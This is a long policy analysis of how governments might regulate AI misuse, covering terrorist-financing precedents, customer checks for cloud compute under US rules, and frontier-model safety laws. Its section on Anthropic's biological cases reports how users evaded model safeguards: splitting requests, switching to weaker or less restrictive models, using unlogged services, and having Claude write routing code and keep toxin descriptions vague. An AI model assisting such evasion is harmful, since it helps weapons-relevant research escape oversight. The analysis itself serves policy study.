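Passing these laws does not ensure that countries and banks apply them. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, reports that 96% of states fully or largely comply with FATF's demand that they make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked files showed that HSBC's Swiss bank had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. When researchers tested how banks screen their customers, many banks did it badly, and those in wealthy countries were among the worst. In the least developed countries,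 evaluators rated 84% of assessed outcomes as having low effectiveness, according to FATF's president, quoted in the Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

### How much money the rules have stopped

The 9/11 Commission's staff estimated that the September 11 plot cost al-Qa'ida between $400,000 and $500,000, about $300,000 of which went through the hijackers' American bank accounts. The estimate leaves out the training camps, which the staff reasoned would have existed anyway. Most attacks cost far less. The Washington Institute's *Follow the Money* (2008) puts the London bombings of 2005, which killed 52 people, at about $15,000, and the Madrid train bombings at about $10,000. A bank can't pick out sums this small unless somebody tells it whose accounts to check.

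By 2004 governments had frozen more than $136 million worldwide, including $36 million in the United States. The staff put al-Qa'ida's income before the attacks at roughly $30 million a year, but the frozen total covered everyone on the lists, not just al-Qa'ida. Governments froze little after the first few months, and courts and lawsuits forced them to return some of the money. Owners often evaded the freezes within weeks.

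Advance notice repeatedly weakened asset freezes. In October 1999 the Security Council gave the Taliban 30 days to surrender Usama bin Ladin before a freeze took effect, and al-Qa'ida used the time to move money out of British and German banks. After the mistaken freezes of 2001, other governments were unwilling to act on America's word alone and insisted on waiting periods, which again warned the owners. Freezing worked better against the Taliban, who were running a country. An American order in 1999 blocked more than $34 million of their assets, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York blocked over $215 million in Afghan central bank gold.

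These figures concern terrorist financing. For money laundering, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime made an often-quoted estimate in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. The estimate is rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. It is also a poor guide to terrorist financing, because terrorists need much less money and often get it legally. There seems to be no comparable estimate of the share of terrorist money that governments stop.

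Morse says that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later have fewer and less deadly attacks. She doesn't claim that the laws are the reason, since a government worried enough about terrorism to pass one is probably taking other measures against it too.

### Costs, and the customers banks drop

Morse cites estimates that compliance costs financial institutions in the United States and Canada $31–32 billion a year. Most of that would be for fighting ordinary crime, so the total overstates what they spend on stopping terrorists. Some of the work costs much the same whatever a bank's size, so it burdens small banks more.

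Banks can also avoid the cost by dropping the customers who cause it, a practice known as de-risking. The nurse in Minneapolis brings in very little money, checking her payments to Somalia takes time, and a missed problem could lead to a large fine. A bank may well decide to stop serving her or the company that transfers her money.

The same thing happens to whole countries. To send money abroad, a small bank needs an account with a larger foreign one (a correspondent relationship), and the number of these relationships has fallen sharply. Caribbean countries that used to have four or five international banks now often have one, which can charge more. For a time, no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Morse attributes this partly to customer checks, along with new rules on bank capital and other causes. She thinks FATF did not foresee it when the listing began. Al-Jarani, writing in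 the Yale Law & Policy Review, argues that rich countries have imposed a failed model on poor ones, which can't spare the resources to run it but would be badly hurt by being blacklisted if they didn't.

Charities are exposed for a similar reason. They often do relief work in places with armed groups, and they may pay for it in cash that a bank cannot trace. FATF has told banks not to let their precautions disrupt humanitarian aid, and it repeated this advice for Myanmar in October 2026. However, a bank that follows the advice still faces the penalty if it misjudges a charity.

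Governments have also made mistakes. Soon after the attacks, the United States froze the American assets of al-Barakaat, a money-transfer network that grew up in Somalia after the country's banks collapsed. The FBI examined its books, with unusual help from the United Arab Emirates, but could not establish that it had funded bin Ladin. The United States returned most of the money after al-Barakaat's American agents sued. It also closed two Islamic charities in Illinois by freezing their funds. The head of one was later convicted of a non-terrorism offence, and prosecutors never charged the other charity. The 9/11 Commission's staff attributed such cases to a failure to distinguish between having links to terrorists and funding them. Intelligence officers could often show that a charity's managers knew terrorists, but seldom that the charity had paid them.

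### The case for the rules

Treasury officials told the commission's staff that they couldn't stop enough money to prevent attacks. They defended the freezes by arguing that public listing ends open fund-raising and makes it harder to collect the large sums needed for a refuge like Afghanistan or a weapon of mass destruction. It also pushes terrorists towards couriers and other slow, costly and unreliable ways of moving money.

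This seems plausible, though it applies much more to expensive projects than to a $15,000 bombing. Al-Qa'ida's income did fall after 2001, but there are several possible reasons. Governments killed or captured some of its main fund-raisers, and Saudi Arabia, where much of the money came from, began to act seriously after al-Qa'ida bombed Riyadh in May 2003.

Roth and colleagues put more weight on investigation. They thought banks help most by knowing who their customers are, so that officials can find a known suspect in an emergency or work out who is paying whom. The hijackers had left a paper trail that connected them to one another and to their helpers abroad. After the attacks, the FBI built a unit that could follow such trails in near real time. Roth and colleagues judged that tracking money had been very effective in finding terrorists and disrupting plots, but they had seen classified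 files that outsiders can't check, and they didn't say how many plots were disrupted.

If they are right, the identity check at the start is more useful than the monitoring that follows, and a low rate of seizures is weak evidence that the system has failed. But records of this kind are useful mainly once investigators have a name or an account to start from, and the same is probably true of a cloud company's records. In an emergency, investigators also need the records quickly. Much of the fast help that American banks gave after the attacks was voluntary and depended on personal relationships with investigators, and in 2004 the staff were not sure that it would continue as memories faded.

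## Customer checks for rented computing power

No US law yet requires cloud companies to verify the identity of everyone who rents their computing power, as banks do for account holders. The Commerce Department proposed such a duty for foreign customers in January 2024 but appears never to have finalised it. In November 2026 the department issued a different rule, now in force, on the computing power that data centres abroad supply to companies from China and other restricted countries. Officials aimed the 2024 proposal at foreign hackers and the 2026 rule at Chinese AI developers, and these aims affect what each would do about a terrorist.

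### What a provider would have to do

Suppose a newly registered company asks to rent eight advanced AI chips from a cloud provider for a month. The provider would first check the company's name, address and payment details against documents. It would then look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Without this step, an attacker could rent the chips through a shell company under someone else's name.

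The provider would then judge the risk by comparing the names with government sanctions lists, which American cloud companies must already follow, and asking what the chips are for. It would rate a university laboratory with published research as low risk, and a company that has no website, pays through a third party and won't name its owner as high risk.

Once the work starts, the provider would monitor its size. It knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it bills for them, and it can measure the traffic between the chips. Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that such information, most of which providers already have, can reveal how much computing a job has used and whether the customer is training a large model or just running one. It reveals little about the job's purpose, because a customer who retrains a model to answer questions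 about tax law and one who retrains it for a terrorist group may leave almost identical usage records.

A rule would also have to define what the provider must report, such as a very large training job or an owner whose documents turn out to be false, and name an office to receive the reports. Banks report to a financial intelligence unit, but no such unit exists for computing power. Finally, the provider would refuse, suspend or close risky accounts. It can do this within seconds, but closing an account won't recover a finished model that the customer has already copied to a private computer.

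### From foreign hackers to AI developers

The idea of checking cloud customers predates concern about AI. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an order directing the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023). They pointed out that a government has finer control over rented computing power than over chips that are sold. The buyer of a chip can use it at will, but a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer gets and withdraw it at any time. They wanted the US government to set a threshold of computing power and update it as the technology changed,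 require providers to keep records and report high-risk customers, build its own expertise, and persuade other countries to do the same.

Egan and Heim wanted to give governments early warning of powerful new models and to close gaps in the export controls on chips. They intended the threshold to exempt anyone not working near the frontier. That is sensible for their purpose, but the threshold would also exempt a terrorist who adapts an existing model.

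Later that month President Biden ordered Commerce to require reports when foreigners used American cloud services to train large models. The department's proposed rule of 29 January 2024 combined the two presidents' orders. It would have required every American provider of rented computing infrastructure to run a customer identification programme. Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verified the customer's identity. If the customer was a company, they would also have had to identify anyone who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25% of it. American providers would also have had to ensure that foreign resellers of their services ran similar programmes.

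The identification duty had no minimum amount of computing power, so it would have covered a foreigner who rented a single server. The narrower reporting duty would have given a provider 15 days to tell Commerce about a foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could also have barred or restricted accounts held by particular foreigners or from particular countries.

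The proposal's legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The proposal therefore covered only foreign customers. Providers would have had to find out whether each customer was American, but would have had no further obligation to the government regarding those who were. The Las Vegas bomber of 2025 was an American soldier, so a rule of this kind would not have covered him even if he had rented computing power.

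In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training. Trump's 2021 order still supports the identity checks. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule as of early December 2026, so the proposal is not binding. The government could revive it quickly after an attack by foreigners, because the public has already commented on a draft.

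### The rule of November 2026

The November rule has a different origin. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the ranking of importers of these chips as Washington tightened its controls on China. Data centres there could then supply computing power to Chinese customers over the internet.

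The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The stated target of the rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is companies from restricted countries, not terrorists. It mentions weapons of mass destruction among the dangers, but in connection with the military and intelligence activities that advanced models could support.

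A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to covered companies. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. Under export law, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability of it.

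The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Katten lists 24 such countries in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Somalia and Yemen. The rule therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. It also covers an independent Malaysian firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese firm, because it applies to indirect access. Somebody planning an attack from Germany would normally fall outside the rule, and a company set up in Yemen to carry out an attack would fall under it only if it used hundreds of chips.

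BIS adds up the computing power that covered companies receive at separate data centres if the sites are connected, physically or digitally, and share resources and workloads as a unified whole. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to keep the chips that serve covered customers apart from the rest.

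BIS regulates the data centres largely through their suppliers. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a supplier is expected to obtain and keep information about the centre's customer checks, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. A foreign data centre that ignores the rule may therefore have trouble buying more chips, which gives BIS leverage over companies that an American rule on cloud services alone might not reach.

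The duty continues after delivery. If a centre in Brazil starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold two years after buying its chips, it needs a licence then, even if a previous owner imported them. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty, according to a separate National Law Review (2026) summary.

Centres that were already supplying this much computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

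The rule exempts computing power that a company uses only for recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the supplier files a report. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption, because it gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they too need a licence.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. An attacker or a Chinese company could therefore rent computing power from one of them without the rule applying.

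### Whether the law covers computing services

BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying cloud computing capacity was not subject to export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale.

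The new rule tries to avoid this difficulty by attaching the licence to the chip. Export law has long restricted goods according to what the buyer will do with them, so a licence requirement is fairly ordinary when a supplier ships chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a Chinese company. The argument is weaker for chips already in place, because nothing moves when a data centre in Thailand signs a new customer. BIS still treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)". Its regulations offer some support, since they define such a transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. Critics can answer that the centre is still the user of its chips and only sells a service.

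BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which doesn't help its case. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that Commerce could control foreigners' access to American technology over a network, as well as its shipment. The House passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. Still, an agency may reasonably ask Congress to confirm a power it thinks it has.

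BIS also claims that part of the control has applied since 2023, under a regulation that requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country. BIS now says that this requirement always covered cases in which such a company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice could therefore have been breaking the law for three years. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies to disclose violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and they seem weaker than that.

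Companies may have trouble getting a court to review the rule. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the statute under which people normally challenge federal agencies, so a company might have to raise a constitutional claim or wait until BIS tried to penalise it. WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement within the government, because BIS's announcement unusually said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

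Even if BIS wins this argument, export law won't support checks on an American who rents chips in the United States. Congress would have to pass a statute for that. The Remote Access Security Act wouldn't support such checks either, because it also concerns foreigners.

### How much computing power an attacker needs

The H100, an Nvidia chip that many cloud companies rent out, can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of eight gives a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of these chips to cross the trigger of 12,000,000. They usually come in servers of eight, and each server has a TPP of 126,656, or about 1% of the trigger.

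| Computing power | Aggregate TPP | Share of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,832 | 0.13% |
| One server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 1.1% |
| 758 H100s | 12,000,656 | 100% |
| Yearly allowance per customer without a licence under the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule | 26,900,000 | 224% |
| The 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model | about 32,400,000 | 270% |

BIS set a trigger that is low by the standards of companies that train advanced models. Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers. The National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips are enough, or four of the large racks in which Nvidia sells them.

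The trigger is still very high for someone who only wants to use an existing model. To run a model, a computer has to hold its weights in memory. Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At four bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. One server, at about 1% of the trigger, can run what was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time. Larger models may need a few servers, and many smaller ones run on a gaming computer.

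Adapting a model takes more computing power than running it, but far less than training one from scratch. One server is often enough to adapt a moderate-sized model. Estimates vary with the model and the method, but even an attacker who needed ten times as many chips as estimated would use well under 758.

The trigger also measures how much computing power a company has at one time, regardless of how long the company keeps it. DeepSeek reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train. With 757 similar chips, just under the trigger, the same work would take about five months instead of two. The rule might slow a Chinese developer training at that scale, but it would not slow a terrorist running a model someone else has already trained.

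To catch a customer with one eight-chip server, BIS would have to lower the rule's threshold by about 99%. The rule would then cover many start-ups and university laboratories, and most of the activity it recorded would be innocent. The 2024 proposal suits this problem better because its identity check had no threshold. The check would not stop a foreign attacker from renting a server, but the provider would have a name, a payment record and internet addresses to give to the police.

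Customer checks would not apply to many plots. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used ChatGPT, and Indian investigators allege that one of the Red Fort accused did too. Chatbot users don't rent chips, and the chatbot's developer is the customer of the cloud company that hosts it. The checks are relevant mainly when attackers run an open-weight or stolen model and lack suitable hardware.

### What carries over from banking

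Cloud computing is easier to supervise than banking in one respect, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google have well over half of the world market. A government could cover a large share of rented computing power by regulating these three companies. All three already have compliance departments, keep billing records and can cut off a customer at once. Smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips would need more help, and an attacker might well prefer them. Online marketplaces where owners rent out spare chips may also be hard to license, as informal money-transfer businesses were after 2001.

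Using records to trace a known suspect also works well for rented computing power. If the police find a cloud company's bill in an attacker's flat, a verified account could lead them to whoever paid and to the owner's other accounts.

Customer checks are worse at detecting wrongdoing in cloud computing than in banking. A bank can stop a payment because the recipient is on a sanctions list, and making that payment is itself the offence. A cloud company can check names against the same list, but few people who plan a first attack are on it. There is also no list of forbidden calculations, and a provider would have to inspect its customers' data to look for dangerous ones.

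Providers often couldn't inspect what customers are computing even if the law allowed it. Customers encrypt what they store, and the H100 and later chips can use encryption to hide data from the provider even while processing it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this protection. The provider can still measure the size and length of a job, so encryption interferes much less with a rule about large training runs than with a search for terrorists.

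Providers that sell capacity to resellers may never learn who uses the chips. The November rule requires suppliers to look beyond their direct customers, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers to the information they need. Katten advises data centres to prohibit resale to restricted companies, reserve the right to audit customers, and keep a running total of the computing power that each group of companies uses. These precautions are workable for a contract involving hundreds of chips, but for a single server they could easily cost more than the rental brings in.

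Checks on cloud customers miss people who use their own chips, such as someone who buys a powerful gaming computer or a second-hand server. Checks at the point of sale would do little about the many machines that people already own. If cloud companies became strict, attackers with some money would have a reason to buy hardware instead. Buying it would take time and might leave a record with a shop or a bank, but the option would still limit what the checks could achieve.

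### Objections from cloud companies and privacy advocates

American cloud companies argue that strict checks would drive customers to foreign competitors. The United States had the same worry about its banks in the 1980s, and it responded by getting other countries to adopt similar rules. For computing power, it can also put conditions on American chips, which many foreign data centres depend on. The November rule does this, but it works only as long as buyers lack a good alternative. If Chinese chips become good enough, each new condition on American chips will make the Chinese ones more attractive.

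Companies also complain that they can't comply with undefined duties. The November rule requires existing data centres to obtain licences if they supply "significant" computing power, but it doesn't explicitly say how much that is. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means 12,000,000 TPP. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may clarify the point, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the comment period does not delay compliance. A company may therefore have to turn customers away before it learns whether it needed to. A government rule issued in the weeks after an attack would probably have more such gaps, since its drafters would have less time.

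The privacy objection is stronger against a rule that covers everyone than against one limited to large customers. A journalist or dissident who rents one server may have a good reason to hide their name, while a company that rents 758 chips can hardly expect anonymity. A store of identity documents is also a target for thieves and governments. Public protest defeated the "know your customer" rule that federal bank regulators proposed in the late 1990s, and a similar rule for computing might meet the same response in ordinary times.

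Supporters reply that a provider can record identity and usage without reading anyone's data. The police would still need a warrant for the contents of an account. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their bank keeps about them. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location, even though a phone company held them. Billing records for computing power seem closer to bank records, while detailed logs of what a customer does each hour might be closer to phone location records.

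The penalties matter as much as the records, because if a government fines providers for serving the wrong customer, some will stop serving whole countries, as banks have done. A software company in Somalia would be likely to lose service, since the November rule covers it based on its headquarters alone, however few chips it rents.

As a compromise, providers could verify everyone who rents AI chips but keep the records themselves, handing them over only on a court order. The government would give up most of its chance of early warning, which is poor anyway for small customers. Investigators could still follow a suspect's trail, which the 9/11 Commission's staff thought was the most useful thing banks had to offer.

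## Mandatory safeguards for models run by their developers

A developer that runs its own model can refuse a request, check what else the user has asked, and close the account. Developers of the leading closed models already do these things, but largely by choice. Laws in the European Union and California require the biggest developers to plan for catastrophic misuse and report serious incidents, but they don't set a standard for how well safeguards must work. An attack involving a closed model would probably lead legislators to set one. In the United States, they would probably also give an official clear authority to take a dangerous model out of use.

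### From a suspicious request to a police report

Before a model's public release, a law could require the developer or an outside tester to measure how much the model helps with dangerous tasks and how well its safeguards hold up, and could forbid release until the results meet a set standard. But the results may be unclear. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says tests clearly showed that the company's 2025 models could not give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biology, though the company can't say the same of its current models.

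Suppose that, after a model's release, a user asks it how to make a certain virus spread more easily. A filter, usually a separate model that the developer has trained to recognise dangerous content, checks the request and perhaps also the answer. The filter blocks any exchange it rates as too dangerous. The main model may also refuse, because the developer trained it to refuse such requests.

A virologist working on a vaccine might ask the same question. Under a verified-access programme, she could prove her identity, employer and project in advance. The developer would then relax the filter for her account, while other users would still get a refusal.

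One blocked question proves little, so the developer would next look at the user's other conversations. People can split a project into parts that each look harmless, and Anthropic found that weapons developers had done this. A developer can notice this only by comparing conversations, so it has to keep them. A law would therefore have to set a retention period and specify whether business customers could still have contracts under which the provider keeps nothing.

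If the pattern looks serious, an investigator takes over. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's team investigates what the user was doing, tries to identify who is behind it, bans the accounts, and uses the findings to improve its safeguards. Anthropic shares information with the authorities "where appropriate", so the company decides what to report. OpenAI decided at this stage not to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. A binding duty would specify what a developer must report, how quickly and to whom.

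If the safeguards keep failing, an official could order the developer to restrict the model to verified users or withdraw it. Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

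The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and tell a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller developers have fewer duties, but all must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

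New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two as a closely related law on frontier safety.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people, was well below that threshold. The EU's definition of a serious incident can cover a single death, even one that a model caused indirectly, so a developer might have to report its model's part in a similar shooting in Europe, but only after the attack. Neither law specifically requires a developer to warn the police about a user who seems to be planning an attack.

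Both laws also leave the choice of safeguards mostly to the developer. In California, a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has probably complied. The Commission has more power to object, since it can judge whether a developer has done enough to reduce the risk.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It would create federal duties similar to California's and, for the largest companies, add an outside judgement on whether their safeguards are good enough. A company's duties would depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years. Each group in the table would also have the duties of the groups above it.

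| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Main duties |
|---|---|
| All | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents |
| Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

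The yearly audit checks only whether a company follows its own framework. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* points out that only the very large developers would face an outside judgement on whether their safety practices are adequate.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A model that brought $50 billion a year in benefits and carried a 1% yearly chance of helping to cause a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss would be $10 billion a year. Many people would find that risk unacceptable, especially after an attack. The definition also doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against medical discoveries or profits.

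A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and any renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Penalties for disobeying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, so the bill would probably rule out another export-control letter like the one of June 2026 on those grounds.

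*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would run this system. The bill gives most of the work to a new under secretary, who would have 180 days to write the main rules. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. Even if Congress passed the bill the day after an attack, most of its safeguards would therefore take effect much later.

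LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. The bill looks very unlikely to pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and it will lapse if it doesn't. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is already rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte.

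The July version of the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's 19 November outline of the rewrite would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The Senate's duty of care

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have discussed a different approach. Their draft would make companies responsible for designing safe products, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. This "duty of care" would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government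 could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also get the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

When Stan wrote in mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that in November Cruz hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. In early December, Congress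 still had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

### What an attack would add

Existing and draft laws already cover testing, audits and incident reports, so the main additions after an attack would be a fixed standard for safeguards and, in the United States, a power to block a model.

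A duty of care doesn't define what is reasonable, and a court might not decide that until years after an attack. A fixed standard would be easier to enforce. For example, it could require a model's safeguards to stop 99% of the dangerous requests in a secret government test while refusing no more than 1% of the harmless ones. An official could then check a model before its release. But the test would go out of date as models and attackers changed, and companies might tune their filters to the kinds of request they expected in the test.

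A power to block models seems the more likely addition, because even Anthropic, a leading developer, has proposed one. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the Commerce Department's order in June, Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge to decide, but shortly after an attack, legislators would probably want somebody who could act faster.

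The wording of these powers could also exclude some AI-enabled attacks. The FRONTIER Act covers catastrophic risks from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons only if the model's help goes beyond what is publicly available. If a chatbot gathered public information for a bomber who killed 40 people with ordinary explosives, the attack would involve neither a covered weapon nor help beyond public information, and would fall below the casualty threshold. Legislators responding to such an attack would have to broaden the bill, which would bring many more conversations under it.

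### Five biological cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives unusually detailed evidence of how safeguards work in practice. It describes five cases in which working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic does not say that they intended harm, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

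In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have changed the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and other AI companies.

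The platform's operator returned within days. The platform then began sending biology questions to other companies' less restrictive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. Some of the platform's users continued to reach Claude through services that keep no record of conversations. The research continued, with editorial help from Claude.

The second researcher worked on bird flu and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because filters blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. If so, the safeguards reduced how much Claude helped but didn't stop the work.

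The filters did much less in the other three cases. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the project was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. One told Claude to keep its descriptions of the substances vague in progress reports. Anthropic designed its filter to keep novices from making known weapons, so the filter let most of this work through.

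Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served harmful purposes. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before publication, goes further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic has not published the conversations, so outsiders can't check either interpretation.

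None of the five cases involved a known terrorist, and all the researchers had more training than most terrorists would. Filters may work better against beginners, who are less likely to know how to make a dangerous request look like ordinary research. But the first two cases show that determined users look for a model that will answer. A binding standard that covered every company hosting a capable model would reduce what users could gain by switching, but it would not cover someone running an open-weight model privately.

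### False alarms and verified access

Stricter filters also block people with good reasons to ask. Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 break-in, said this happened when it investigated the attack, which the safeguards had failed to prevent. A request to explain an attacker's commands contains those commands, so a filter can easily mistake it for a malicious request.

False alarms are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose that ten out of a million biology conversations come from attackers, and a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about ten conversations from attackers and 10,000 from innocent users. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take nearly 1,700 hours. If the developer reported every flagged user to the police, the useful reports would be hard to find among the false ones.

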